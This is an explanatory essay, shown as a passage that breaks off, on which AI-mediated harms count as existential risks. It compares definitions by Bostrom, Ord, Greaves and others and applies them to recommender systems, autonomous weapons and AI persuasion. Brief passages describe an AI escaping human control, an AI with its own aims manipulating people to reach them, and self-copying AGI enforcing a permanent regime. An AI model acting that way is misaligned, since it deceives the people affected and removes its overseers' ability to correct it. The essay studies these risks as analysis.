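# Which AI-mediated harms count as existential risks

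## What an existential risk is and who has to decide what counts

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. This meaning is more exact than the term's everyday use suggests. Familiar candidates include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and an advanced artificial intelligence that escapes human control. People agree much less about AI systems already in use. Some writers call recommender systems, autonomous weapons and AI persuasion existential risks. Others think these technologies only make a catastrophe from some other source more likely, or class them as serious harms of a different kind. Funders, career advisers, regulators and survey designers all have to decide which harms count.

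### Where the definitions come from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in this sense, sorted risks by scope and intensity in *Existential Risks* (2002). Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be personal, local or global. Intensity is how badly each member of the group would fare. People can recover from an endurable risk or find ways to live with it, while a terminal one kills or permanently cripples them. A life sentence in prison is personal and terminal, and a genocide is local and terminal. Bostrom classed a worldwide recession, a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years as global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Their bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

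Bostrom treated probability as a separate matter and set a low threshold for it. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk of its time because the people involved could not be sure. Taken literally, this rule would include almost any global disaster, since hardly any has zero chance of ending in extinction. Bostrom applied it more narrowly, excluding a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, for example, because it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential. Still, calling something an existential risk is not much use to a decision-maker until someone attaches a rough probability to it.

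Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, extended the grid to cover future generations. The scope scale now went up to "pan-generational", which covers all or almost all future generations, and the severity scale went up to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic drop in quality of life. An existential risk has to be both pan-generational and crushing. The new definition also included humanity's potential for "desirable future development", so a civilisation could survive and grow rich but still count as ruined if it had settled permanently into a dismal state. Bostrom used "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, so it would not in itself be a catastrophe if our descendants were no longer *Homo sapiens*.

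Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, uses a shorter form: an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview about his book of that name, Ord explained potential as the value of the best futures that humanity could realistically reach. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divided existential catastrophes according to what gets locked in. (Lock-in is the point at which a regime, institution or set of values becomes effectively permanent.)

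Extinction means that nobody is left alive, for example after an engineered pandemic with no survivors. In an unrecoverable collapse, some people survive but civilisation never returns. Ord's example, in an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, is a disaster that ruins the environment so thoroughly that the survivors and all their descendants remain foragers. In a permanent dystopia, civilisation is intact but terrible. Ord described "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has taken global power and nobody can ever escape it.

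All these definitions leave some room for argument about how much humanity must lose and how to measure the loss. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys more precise alternatives.

### Terrible disasters that do not qualify

A global catastrophe is a disaster that causes enormous harm worldwide but that humanity could still recover from. On the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *How can we save the world?* (2021), Ord mentioned a common but arbitrary threshold, the death of 10% of the people on Earth. The Black Death may have come close to this, as may the diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas after 1492. The 1918 influenza reached every inhabited continent and killed perhaps 3% of the world's population.

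Under Ord's definition, a disaster that killed most of the people alive would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt. In the same conversation, he gave a more extreme example, in which humanity destroys almost all life on Earth, lives on a barren planet and eventually returns to a flourishing existence. He called that "an unspeakably bad error" but set it aside as a different subject.

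How many disasters are recoverable depends on how easily people can rebuild civilisation, and Ord is fairly hopeful that they can. Civilisation arose independently at least five times after the last ice age, in places as far apart as China and South America. But humans had already lived for about 190,000 years without it, and a badly damaged climate might make it harder to build a second time. The death toll alone therefore doesn't determine whether a disaster is existential, since humanity may be able to recover from one that kills billions, while a permanent world dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe with far fewer deaths.

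An existential risk factor raises the probability of an existential catastrophe but need not be one itself. Ord's example, in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), is war between great powers.

### Why the label carries weight

Much of the money and advice that depends on how these terms are defined comes from effective altruism, a movement that Ord co-founded. Its members try to work out, using evidence and reasoning, how to help others as much as possible. They sort problems into broad cause areas, such as global poverty, animal welfare and the long-term future, which compete for the same donations and careers. Supporters of work on the long-term future hold a view called longtermism, which says that helping future generations should be a key moral priority of our time.

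Ord argues that people today cannot leave existential catastrophes to later generations, who could not repair one and might not exist after it. He makes this exception in response to the objection that longtermism is unnecessary because, if economic growth continues, people in later centuries will be richer and more capable than anyone today and can solve their own problems.

Bostrom's 2013 paper uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how much worse extinction could be than a catastrophe that some people survive. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the largest gap between peace and the 99% war. He thought the gap between the two wars was very much larger, because only the war that kills everyone would end human history.

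Bostrom then put numbers on it. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That gives 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Now suppose that a project cuts the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. Its expected value (the size of the benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it) is

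10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million. A project that was certain to save a million people would be worth a hundredth as much.

The result depends heavily on Bostrom's assumptions that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived and whether or not the person exists yet. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, the same tiny cut in probability is worth 80 lives.

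Ord is uneasy about the argument too. He told the Future of Life Institute that reasoning from a minute probability and an astronomical number of people had always struck him as a bit like a trick, and that he did not feel convinced even though he could not find the faulty step. He prefers to rest the case on several grounds, including the harm to people alive at the time and a duty to pass on what earlier generations built. He also puts the total risk at about one in six over the next hundred years. A probability that high justifies concern without the astronomical numbers. Claims that a technology is existentially important depend far more on those numbers when its contribution is small and uncertain, and the claims at issue for AI systems already in use are of this kind.

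The word also affects how people treat one another's work. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that effective altruists tend to think someone working on asteroid risk is tackling the real issue, but may think "that's not one of my people" about someone trying to ease tensions between China and America. Yet Ord puts the asteroid risk far below 1% a century, and he thinks that removing the threat of great-power war would cut total existential risk much more.

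### Three technologies that are hard to place

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what a user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed or the next video to play. It typically uses past behaviour to predict what each person will click on, watch or share, and puts those items first. Critics blame such systems for compulsive use, political division and the spread of falsehoods. These harms would need further steps to lead to an existential catastrophe. For instance, a public that no longer agrees on basic facts might respond badly to a pandemic or a war scare, and the pandemic or resulting war would be the direct cause of the catastrophe.

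An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Some naval guns have shot at incoming missiles this way for decades, and the current dispute is mostly about mobile weapons that hunt for vehicles or people. One worry is that machines on opposing sides could escalate a crisis faster than their commanders can stop it. Another worry is tyranny. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, part of a career guide from an organisation with roots in effective altruism, points out that a dictator today needs the loyalty of large numbers of soldiers. If AI ran most of the military, one person could in principle control it.

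AI persuasion is the use of AI-generated messages or conversation to change what people believe or do. Examples include a chatbot talking someone out of a conspiracy theory and a campaign using AI to write a different appeal to every voter. The existential worry is that a regime could use these tools to make its control over people permanent, or that an AI system with its own aims could achieve them through manipulation. Fitch raised that last possibility with Ord as an alternative to machines overpowering people by force.

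These cases are hard partly because the route to catastrophe is indirect or disputed. A large enough asteroid would end civilisation by itself, whereas the routes sketched above also require a pandemic, a war, a would-be dictator or a much more capable AI. People who accept the early steps often reject the later ones.

The other difficulty is that the technologies already exist, and researchers who study them can observe only harms that societies have so far survived. This evidence may show how common a harm is, and perhaps how fast it is growing, but it is a much weaker guide to whether the harm could become irreversible.

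Convergence Analysis, a research group whose explainer compares Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, argues that an existential catastrophe could happen slowly or without anyone noticing. It also warns against applying the term to events that would not destroy the vast majority of humanity's potential. By this standard, gradual harm from recommender systems could count as an existential risk, but only if it could become that severe.

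### Who needs a verdict

A grantmaker has to decide what a proposal competes against. Suppose a university team wants money to audit video recommendations. If the funder regards recommender systems as an existential risk, the team competes with projects on engineered pandemics and loss of control of AI, and it can argue that even a very small reduction in risk is worth paying for. Otherwise it competes with projects on, for example, public health or the quality of news, and it has to show a benefit to people alive today.

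Career advisers influence how people spend years of their working lives. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) describes a public list of the issues where additional people can do the most good. Whether a problem is existential affects its ranking, as climate change shows. 80,000 Hours expects warming to be extremely damaging but unlikely to end civilisation, complains that people often mislabel risks as existential, and recommends climate work only after several other problems. This is partly because philanthropists already spend $6–10 billion a year on climate change, against about $1 billion on preventing pandemics. Ord gave Wiblin and colleagues a best guess of one in a thousand for an existential catastrophe from climate change this century, mainly because the models might be missing something. His view of the danger is not far from 80,000 Hours',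 but an adviser still has to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to call climate change an existential risk.

Whether a harm counts as an existential risk affects when a regulator should act. Governments usually tighten rules after accidents reveal harms. Bostrom argued in 2002 that this approach cannot work for existential risks, because there is no opportunity to learn from the error. A regulator who classifies autonomous weapons as an existential risk therefore has a reason to restrict them before the evidence is conclusive. A regulator who does not can rely more on testing, incident reports and liability, though the weapons' ordinary harms may still justify a ban.

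Survey designers need a question that all respondents read the same way. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which the typical AI researcher put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at more than 5%, with human extinction given as an example. Some respondents may have had only extinction in mind, and others a permanent dictatorship as well. Specialists can also be imprecise. Convergence Analysis quotes a paper on pandemics that gives each one a "one in ten thousand chance of causing an existential risk", which literally means the chance of causing a risk but was presumably meant as the chance of causing a catastrophe.

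All four can work through the judgement in the same order:

1. Choose a definition. Decide how much of its future's value humanity would have to lose, and for how long.
2. Check how existing lists of causes and risks classify the harm, and which definition each list assumes.
3. Trace the route from the harm to extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent dystopia, link by link, and estimate how much the technology adds to the probability of getting there.
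4. Judge recommender systems, autonomous weapons and AI persuasion separately, since their routes differ.
5. Weigh the cost of a mistake. If the category is too wide, money and attention drift away from the largest dangers; if it is too narrow, a real one may go without either.

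## Choosing a definition: how much must be lost, and for how long

Most of the harms people fear from recommender systems, autonomous weapons and AI persuasion would leave many people alive, so whether they count as existential catastrophes depends heavily on the definition. Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, compares definitions based on extinction, actual loss of value, expected loss of value, and loss of potential. Each definition gives awkward answers in some cases, and several of these cases involve permanent dictatorship, one of the main ways AI might ruin the future without killing everyone.

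### Extinction only

The simplest definition counts only human extinction. Greaves revises it before testing it. Under the laws of physics, humanity will certainly die out eventually, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. Like Bostrom, she allows for descendants who are no longer *Homo sapiens*, and she adds that they might leave an uninhabitable Earth and live well on other planets. Her revised definition counts only "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

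Even the repaired definition has trouble with machines that replace us. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, imagines that engineers copy a religious extremist's mind into a computer. The copies multiply, become far cleverer than people, kill everyone and build a thriving civilisation across the cosmos. Intelligent life from Earth survives and prospers, so this isn't a catastrophe under a definition based only on intelligent life. Torres suggests basing the definition instead on the people now alive and any future population that we care about. The scenario then counts as a catastrophe, as expected, but the definition now depends on a value judgement, and people often choose extinction as their criterion to avoid making one.

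The larger problem is that the definition leaves out lasting losses short of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Under the extinction definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, even though humanity had already lost nearly everything worth having when the regime took over. Greaves adds the case of a climate so badly damaged that the Earth can only ever support a much smaller population.

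Moral views also differ on whether extinction would be a disaster. Some theories count only benefits and harms to particular people, and it is unclear what they imply about people who never come to exist. Others give so much weight to suffering that premature extinction might not be bad at all. Greaves assumes for simplicity that it would be enormously bad and uses it as a benchmark, defining an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad or worse. Anyone who rejects this assumption needs another benchmark.

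Cotton-Barratt and Ord still recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that is all the speaker means, because more people will understand it. This is especially good advice for survey designers, since the wording of a question can change the answers.

### Value actually lost

A broader definition counts any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. We can only tell in hindsight whether an event qualifies. Suppose a dictator used AI to take over the world and the regime looked permanent. If it fell ten years later, observers who had called the takeover an existential catastrophe would have been wrong, though they could truthfully have said at the time that it carried a high existential risk.

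In Greaves's troubling case, which is much more ordinary, someone helps a stranger across the road. This slightly changes who is later born, and a century on, the altered events produce a permanent totalitarian regime. By this definition, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe.

Most of the harm from extinction or permanent tyranny comes afterwards, over the whole of the future. Counting only the harm that is part of the event itself, as the drownings are part of a tsunami, would therefore exclude these standard examples as well as the road-crossing. Greaves finds the verdict on the road-crossing a little strange but not clearly wrong. Nobody could have foreseen the result, and refusing to help could just as easily have led to a tyranny, so the verdict is no reason to refuse to help strangers.

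The same difficulty affects any technology that billions of people use. Recommender systems have already changed who meets whom and what people read, so they will help cause almost everything that happens later, good and bad. A funder needs to know which effects are foreseeable, so it has to work with probabilities.

### Expected value lost

Cotton-Barratt and Ord count an event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of expected value. Expected value here is an average over all the ways the future might go, with each future weighted by its probability. Greaves turns the idea into an inequality, which in slightly simplified notation is

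E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X]).

V is the value of the way things turn out, and E[V] is its expected value given the evidence available to whoever is judging. C is the event in question, so the left-hand side is the expected value that humanity loses through C. X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, so the bracket on the right is the expected value that extinction would destroy. This difference leaves out anything good that would exist without us, such as the pleasures of distant aliens. The loss threshold, α, is a fraction below 1. C is an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than that fraction of what extinction would destroy.

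Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She does not try to be more exact because the concept itself is similarly vague. The choice can still determine whether a harm counts as an existential risk, as a hypothetical example shows.

Say that the future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. A dictatorship then takes over the world. There is an 80% chance that it is permanent, in which case the future is worth 10, and a 20% chance that it ends and the future is worth 100 after all. The expected value is now

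0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28.

Humanity has lost 72 of the 100 it would have lost through extinction, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe at α = 50% but not at α = 90%.

If the chance of permanence is p, the loss is 90 × p. At α = 50%, the dictatorship qualifies once p is above about 56%. At α = 90%, it can never qualify, because the loss must exceed 90, and even a regime certain to be permanent would destroy exactly 90. The stricter threshold excludes any tyranny, however secure, that preserves at least a tenth of the future's value. Choosing 90% may therefore rule out most dystopias before any evidence is considered.

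The threshold applies to the catastrophe, not to everything that makes it more likely. Suppose a persuasion technology raises the probability of this same takeover by one percentage point. The expected loss is 0.01 × 72, or 0.72 out of 100, far below either threshold. The technology would be an existential risk factor, perhaps an important one, but its arrival would not be an existential catastrophe. A grantmaker should therefore use α to judge the dictatorship and separately estimate how much the technology adds to its probability.

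An expected-value definition also allows more than one existential catastrophe in the same scenario. If people in the example lost their last hope of escape, the expected value would fall from 28 to 10, a loss of 64% of what remained. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count this as a second existential catastrophe. They call an event that greatly increases expected value an "existential eucatastrophe". People escaping and recovering would be an example.

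### Bad news is not the catastrophe

Greaves illustrates a difficulty with the phrase "E[V if C]" using an example she calls Secret lock-in. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has already made the regime permanent, and only the dictator's inner circle knows. If everyone else later found out, would that discovery be an existential catastrophe?

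One standard way of working out "E[V if C]" counts the discovery as the catastrophe, even though it seems obvious that the catastrophe was the takeover and that the discovery only reveals it. This method, conditioning, discards every possibility in which C does not happen and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people living under the regime think there is a 10% chance that it is permanent, and that the future is worth 10 if it is and 100 if it is not. They expect a value of 91, but only 10 conditional on discovering proof of permanence. The discovery appears to destroy 81 points of value, although it does not change how secure the regime is.

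Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which means working out what would follow if C happened and everything before it stayed the same. Finding the proof does not make the regime permanent, so the chance of permanence stays at 10%, the expected value stays at 91, and the discovery is not a catastrophe. The takeover still is one, because it caused the loss. She admits that someone could accept the odd verdict without spending money foolishly, since the only way to make the bad news less likely is to make good news less likely too. Still, the distinction between causing a loss and discovering one is useful with AI. An audit might show that a recommender system does far more damage than anyone thought, which would lower everyone's estimate of the future's value even though the audit did none of the damage.

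Her approach has its own weakness when the event is already in the past. If a permanent dictatorship had taken over in 2010 and everyone had known it since, people's probabilities in 2023 would already include the takeover. Adding it again would change nothing, so the inequality would show no loss. Greaves suggests judging the event by the probabilities that held before it happened. Anyone assessing a technology that is already in use needs to do something similar. The spread of social media, for example, will look harmless if the comparison starts from a world that already contains it.

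Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid both problems by using objective probabilities, which do not depend on what anyone knows. In Secret lock-in, the objective chance of escape is already close to zero before the discovery. Greaves takes this option seriously and mentions President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". She leans against it because such chances depend on the level at which one describes the world. Descriptions from physics, psychology and political science might each lead to a different number, and it is unclear which one to use.

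### Potential lost

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions use the word "potential", which Greaves thinks could mean several things. One possible meaning is the value of the best future that is still possible. Her counterexample to this reading is a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as before, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential, even though expected value would have dropped from 100 to about 11 with the invented values above.

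Cotton-Barratt and Ord raise a similar case against Bostrom's wording. They imagine a regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. If this is not an existential catastrophe, the definition misses the kind of event it was meant to cover. If it is, and people later escape, then the loss was not permanent, though the definition requires it to be.

Another reading measures potential by how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could. Greaves rejects this reading, since many of the worst outcomes are bad because people are not expected to act wisely. It would largely exclude permanent dictatorship, as well as a public that a persuasive AI had talked into giving up its freedom, because it assumes that everyone does the best possible thing.

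She concludes that potential makes sense only when it accounts for how likely each future is, and that it then amounts to expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord add that the different definitions usually give the same result. For example, an engineered pandemic that leaves no survivors qualifies under all of them. The definitions give different results for harms that are survivable, uncertain and possibly reversible, which include most of the harms people fear from AI systems already in use.

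None of this settles what is valuable. Torres points out that an anarcho-primitivist might think humanity would reach its potential by returning to hunting and gathering, while others would measure progress by happiness rather than economic output. Two advisers could use the same α and probabilities and still disagree about a world where people are content because an AI manages their opinions. They should find out whether they disagree about facts or values before arguing over the label.

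### Permanence as a separate test

The inequality doesn't directly specify how long a loss must last. Greaves shows why this matters with a deliberately unrealistic case. This century, a powerful sadist creates more people than are expected to live after 2200, and all of them live in torment. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. The total loss could be as great as that from extinction, even though civilisation recovers completely.

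Adding a condition of permanence would exclude such cases. Greaves suggests in a footnote that this could mean that, at every later date, humanity has lost a large fraction of the value still to come from that date onwards. A dictatorship that never ends meets this condition, but the sadist's case does not, because the loss is no longer a large fraction of the remaining value from 2200 onwards.

Torres thinks that requiring the loss to be "permanent" is too strict. A civilisation might lie in ruins for millions or even billions of years before recovering, and the damage would not have been permanent. If value builds up evenly over a billion habitable years (Bostrom's figure), a regime that ruined the first 900 million would destroy 90% of it, while a tyranny lasting a thousand years would destroy one part in a million.

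A harm therefore doesn't have to be strictly permanent to count as existential, but it must last far longer than a few centuries unless the future is short. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses "lock-in" for any feature of the world that stays stable for centuries, millennia or longer. A harm could easily count as lock-in by that definition and still be far from existential.

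No historical record can show directly that a social harm will last a million years, so the useful evidence is how such harms usually end and whether anything now prevents them from ending that way. They usually end because dictators die, soldiers refuse orders, foreign rivals win wars, or later generations stop believing what their parents believed. The table gives a rough ordering of what an assessor might find.

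| Finding | What it implies about permanence |
|---|---|
| Some places have reversed the harm through new laws, products or habits | People can undo it under present conditions |
| The harm has lasted for several decades | Very little, given the length of time at stake |
| The harm weakens the courts, elections or press that could correct it | Recovery is becoming harder but may still happen |
| The harm reaches every country | Nobody outside it can offer help or an alternative |
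| Machines enforce the harm and can maintain themselves without human consent | The usual ways out may have closed |

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, explain how the last of these could come about. They expect it to depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. A ruler could have such a system enforce a constitution. Unlike a human official, it could make exact copies of itself, store backups in many places and compare itself with them to check that its goals had not drifted. They also describe space settlement as a mechanism. The distances between stars might let a group hold its territory against a much stronger attacker, so the first division of territory could last indefinitely. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds two more mechanisms, the first immortal beings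 and people's ability to modify themselves in lasting ways.

These arguments concern technologies that do not yet exist in the required form. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill (2025) expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. This is his personal judgement, and he says he is not confident that the events that would cause the fall will occur.

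A short-lived harm can also lead to a permanent one. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who at first secures power for only ten years, uses that time to find ways of holding on for another twenty, and gets AGI before the twenty years are up. The regime is not permanent before that last step, but it is already an existential risk factor, even when it can last only a decade. Its seriousness depends on the chance that each extension succeeds.

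Often nobody can know whether a harm is permanent. The people in Secret lock-in have good reason to hope but are wrong, and people who despair can also be wrong. A sensible approach is to estimate a range for the probability of permanence and check whether it crosses the threshold, which was about 56% in the dictatorship example at α = 50%. If informed people's estimates run from 60% to 90%, they can agree on the label despite disagreeing about the number. If their estimates run from 5% to 80%, they should report the range, because a yes or no would hide most of what they know.

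### Is a threshold the right tool?

A threshold divides futures into two groups, and Bostrom's maxipok rule relies on this division. Under the rule, people acting out of impartial concern should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule ignores differences among OK outcomes. Suppose α = 50%, extinction is worth 0 and the future is now worth 100. Events that would reduce the future's value to 60 or to 95 both leave an OK outcome, so maxipok gives no reason to prefer the second.

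In a 2013 comment quoted by MacAskill and Assadi, Bostrom acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", the very good and the very bad, and less useful when many equally plausible futures lie along a continuous range. He also thought that many civilisations, once they were good enough, might gradually approach the best one possible.

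MacAskill and Assadi call the two-category picture Dichotomy and argue that it is probably false. They define it more precisely as the claim that possible futures cluster tightly around two values, one near zero and one very high, and that no action can move an outcome outside both clusters. If that were true, the only thing worth doing for the long-term future would be to shift probability from the low cluster to the high one.

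They separate the two ways an action can help. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The subscript x stands for the action and b for a baseline in which the time or money is wasted. Measured from the value of a catastrophe, the action's overall impact is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The first part is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if catastrophe is avoided.

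In their main example, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If survival without the government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = +1, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Overall, the government makes things worse by 4, yet following maxipok would mean creating it. With these figures, it would be worth having only if it reduced the future's value by less than 1%.

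The example is persuasive because a permanent 5% loss is as bad, in expected value, as a 5% chance of extinction, yet it would not count as an existential catastrophe at any threshold Greaves considers. A funder who supports only work on existential risks would therefore pay a great deal to prevent the 5% chance of extinction and nothing to prevent the 5% loss.

Whether such cases are common depends on whether Dichotomy is at least roughly right. MacAskill and Assadi consider several arguments for it. One is that perhaps any society that survives and becomes reasonably good will go on to become nearly perfect. They reply that an immortal dictator might discover what is morally right and not care, or might avoid the subject so as not to be persuaded. Another is that value may have a ceiling, and that a happy, free population of a hundred billion people would already be close to it. They reply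 that there seems to be no matching floor, because it always seems possible to add more suffering, so bad futures could still differ enormously in value.

The argument they find hardest to dismiss is that the best use of resources might be over a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. If so, a future would be close to worthless unless people aimed for exactly the right thing. They remain undecided. In one survey, more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way.

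They also think that Dichotomy would probably fail even if the best uses of resources were that much better. Different groups may divide the future's resources, with some using their share superbly and others wasting it, so the total value could fall anywhere between the extremes. Uncertainty spreads the possibilities further. They propose focusing on "grand challenges" rather than only on existential catastrophe. Grand challenges are events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

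### Replies to the case against maxipok

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Ord's co-author on the 2015 definition, objected to MacAskill and Assadi's argument when it appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). He starts from the fact that Bostrom offered maxipok "at best" as a rule of thumb, which cannot be false but can give good advice more or less often than its rivals. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi refute a much stronger principle, and have to attribute an implausibly strong form of Dichotomy to its supporters. Before giving up maxipok, he would want practical guidance on finding better actions, not just a proof that some exist.

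Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. On this view, most things humanity could lock in that have predictable long-term effects and lead away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been, making them existential catastrophes even at α = 90%. He presents this as an intuition and allows for exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not. If he is right, a regime that used AI persuasion to fix a population's values permanently would usually qualify. On MacAskill and Assadi's view, such a regime might lose 5% or 95% of the future's value, so whether it counted as an existential catastrophe would depend on details that nobody can yet estimate.

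One commenter objected that maxipok is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent. Another questioned the argument about dividing resources. If space were split among a vast number of groups, good and bad choices would largely average out and the total value would hardly vary, so the main task would be to avoid extinction before the split.

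The averaging argument works only if the groups' choices are independent. A technology that had influenced all the groups beforehand could shift the average itself, as might happen if most of the world took its moral advice from a few AI systems. The same commenter also doubted that an AGI would keep its values fixed forever, since new evidence might change the concepts it used to express them. That would weaken the case for permanent dictatorship as well as the case for lasting trajectory changes.

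The world-government example shows that maxipok fails as an exact rule, but Bostrom didn't claim it was exact. A threshold is still useful for deciding what to call an event, as long as nobody treats everything below it as unimportant. MacAskill and Assadi also use a threshold. Theirs, for grand challenges, is a 0.1% change in the value of the whole future, which is 500 times lower than α = 50%. It would include many more AI-mediated harms, but it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether a change that small was real.

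For recommender systems, autonomous weapons and AI persuasion, the most workable definition uses expected value with α at 50%. This fits the ordinary meaning of losing "most" of the future's value and, unlike 90%, can include dystopias that are terrible but not worthless. The chance that a harm is permanent needs a separate estimate, as does any smaller but lasting effect on the future. It is also disputed whether the loss must come from one decisive event. A lower threshold would add few temporary harms. If a technology made the world 5% worse for only a century, a billion-year future would lose about five billionths of its value.

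## How existing lists of causes and risks classify AI harms

Few funders, advisers or governments sort AI risks by how much of the future's value is at stake. A career adviser wants to know where one more person would do the most good. A legislator needs a definition that courts can apply, and an AI company needs one it can use to test models before release. The same technology can therefore rank high on one list and be missing from another, even when the people who wrote them agree on how dangerous it is.

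### Career advice

In November 2026, 80,000 Hours listed seven "core problems" on its site: loss of control of AI, extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change. It also listed six "emerging priorities", including catastrophic AI misuse and gradual disempowerment, in which competition leads people to hand control to AI little by little. Recommender systems, autonomous weapons and AI persuasion had no entries of their own, although the site's *Topic archive* has a heading for false ideas on social media among its "other pressing problems".

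The 80,000 Hours list includes factory farming and global health because it was not meant to cover only existential risks. It ranks problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how solvable they seem. 80,000 Hours says the list would have to be totally different if everyone followed its advice. A problem can therefore move down the list because other people have started working on it, even if it is just as dangerous as before.

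A cause can also rank highly without the existential argument. 80,000 Hours thinks risks from AI and biotechnology would plausibly stay at the top for someone who cared only about people alive today, if they expected AGI to transform the world and to arrive as soon as 2030.

80,000 Hours covers AI persuasion under power concentration. Its *Extreme power concentration* describes how a small group might use AI to seize control of institutions, or become rich enough to bypass them. The group might also benefit from "epistemic interference", meaning anything that weakens most people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. One example is a lobbying campaign in which AI tailors its efforts to each member of Congress and offers help with re-election.

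80,000 Hours does not know how well such campaigns would work, because people's defences may already be quite good. It thinks epistemic interference probably wouldn't lead to extreme power concentration by itself, but could contribute to it. That makes AI persuasion an existential risk factor, assuming the resulting concentration of power is severe and lasting enough to be an existential catastrophe.

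The same article includes a scenario in which, by 2035, a few AI executives control the systems that filter news and government briefings, and everything people read on social media is reassuring. This is as close as the article comes to discussing recommender systems. The danger in the scenario comes from who controls the information, which is a different problem from an ordinary feed that favours angry posts because they get more clicks.

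The topic of autonomous weapons is split across several entries. The article on power concentration discusses how someone might use military AI to stage a coup. It notes that even a successful coup would give control of only one government, and no government today makes all the important decisions about the future. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* is mostly about AI helping people invent weapons of mass destruction, especially biological ones, and mentions autonomous weapons only as something hackers might gain access to.

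80,000 Hours' account of hacking explains much of this arrangement. The organization considers cyberwarfare unlikely to threaten humanity's existence directly. But a cyberattack could trigger the release of nuclear weapons or give a group the information it needs to make a pathogen, so any existential risk from hacking would most likely "run through another existential risk". If autonomous weapons and AI persuasion work the same way, it makes sense for lists to give the catastrophe an entry and include the technologies within it.

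80,000 Hours also adds and removes entries for editorial reasons. When it reorganised the list in June 2025, it merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict, so they lost their own heading but are still covered. It also removed improving institutional decision-making, which it still considers very important, because it was hard to rank a way of solving problems against the problems themselves. An article on AI-enabled power grabs replaced most of the coverage in an older one on "stable totalitarianism", partly because a small group could gain a dangerous amount of control without being totalitarian in the traditional sense.

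### Grants and forum topics

The funder Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It has directed more than $8 billion in grants since 2014 and works through 14 funds. It chooses causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability (the chance that more money would lead to progress), nearly the same criteria that 80,000 Hours uses.

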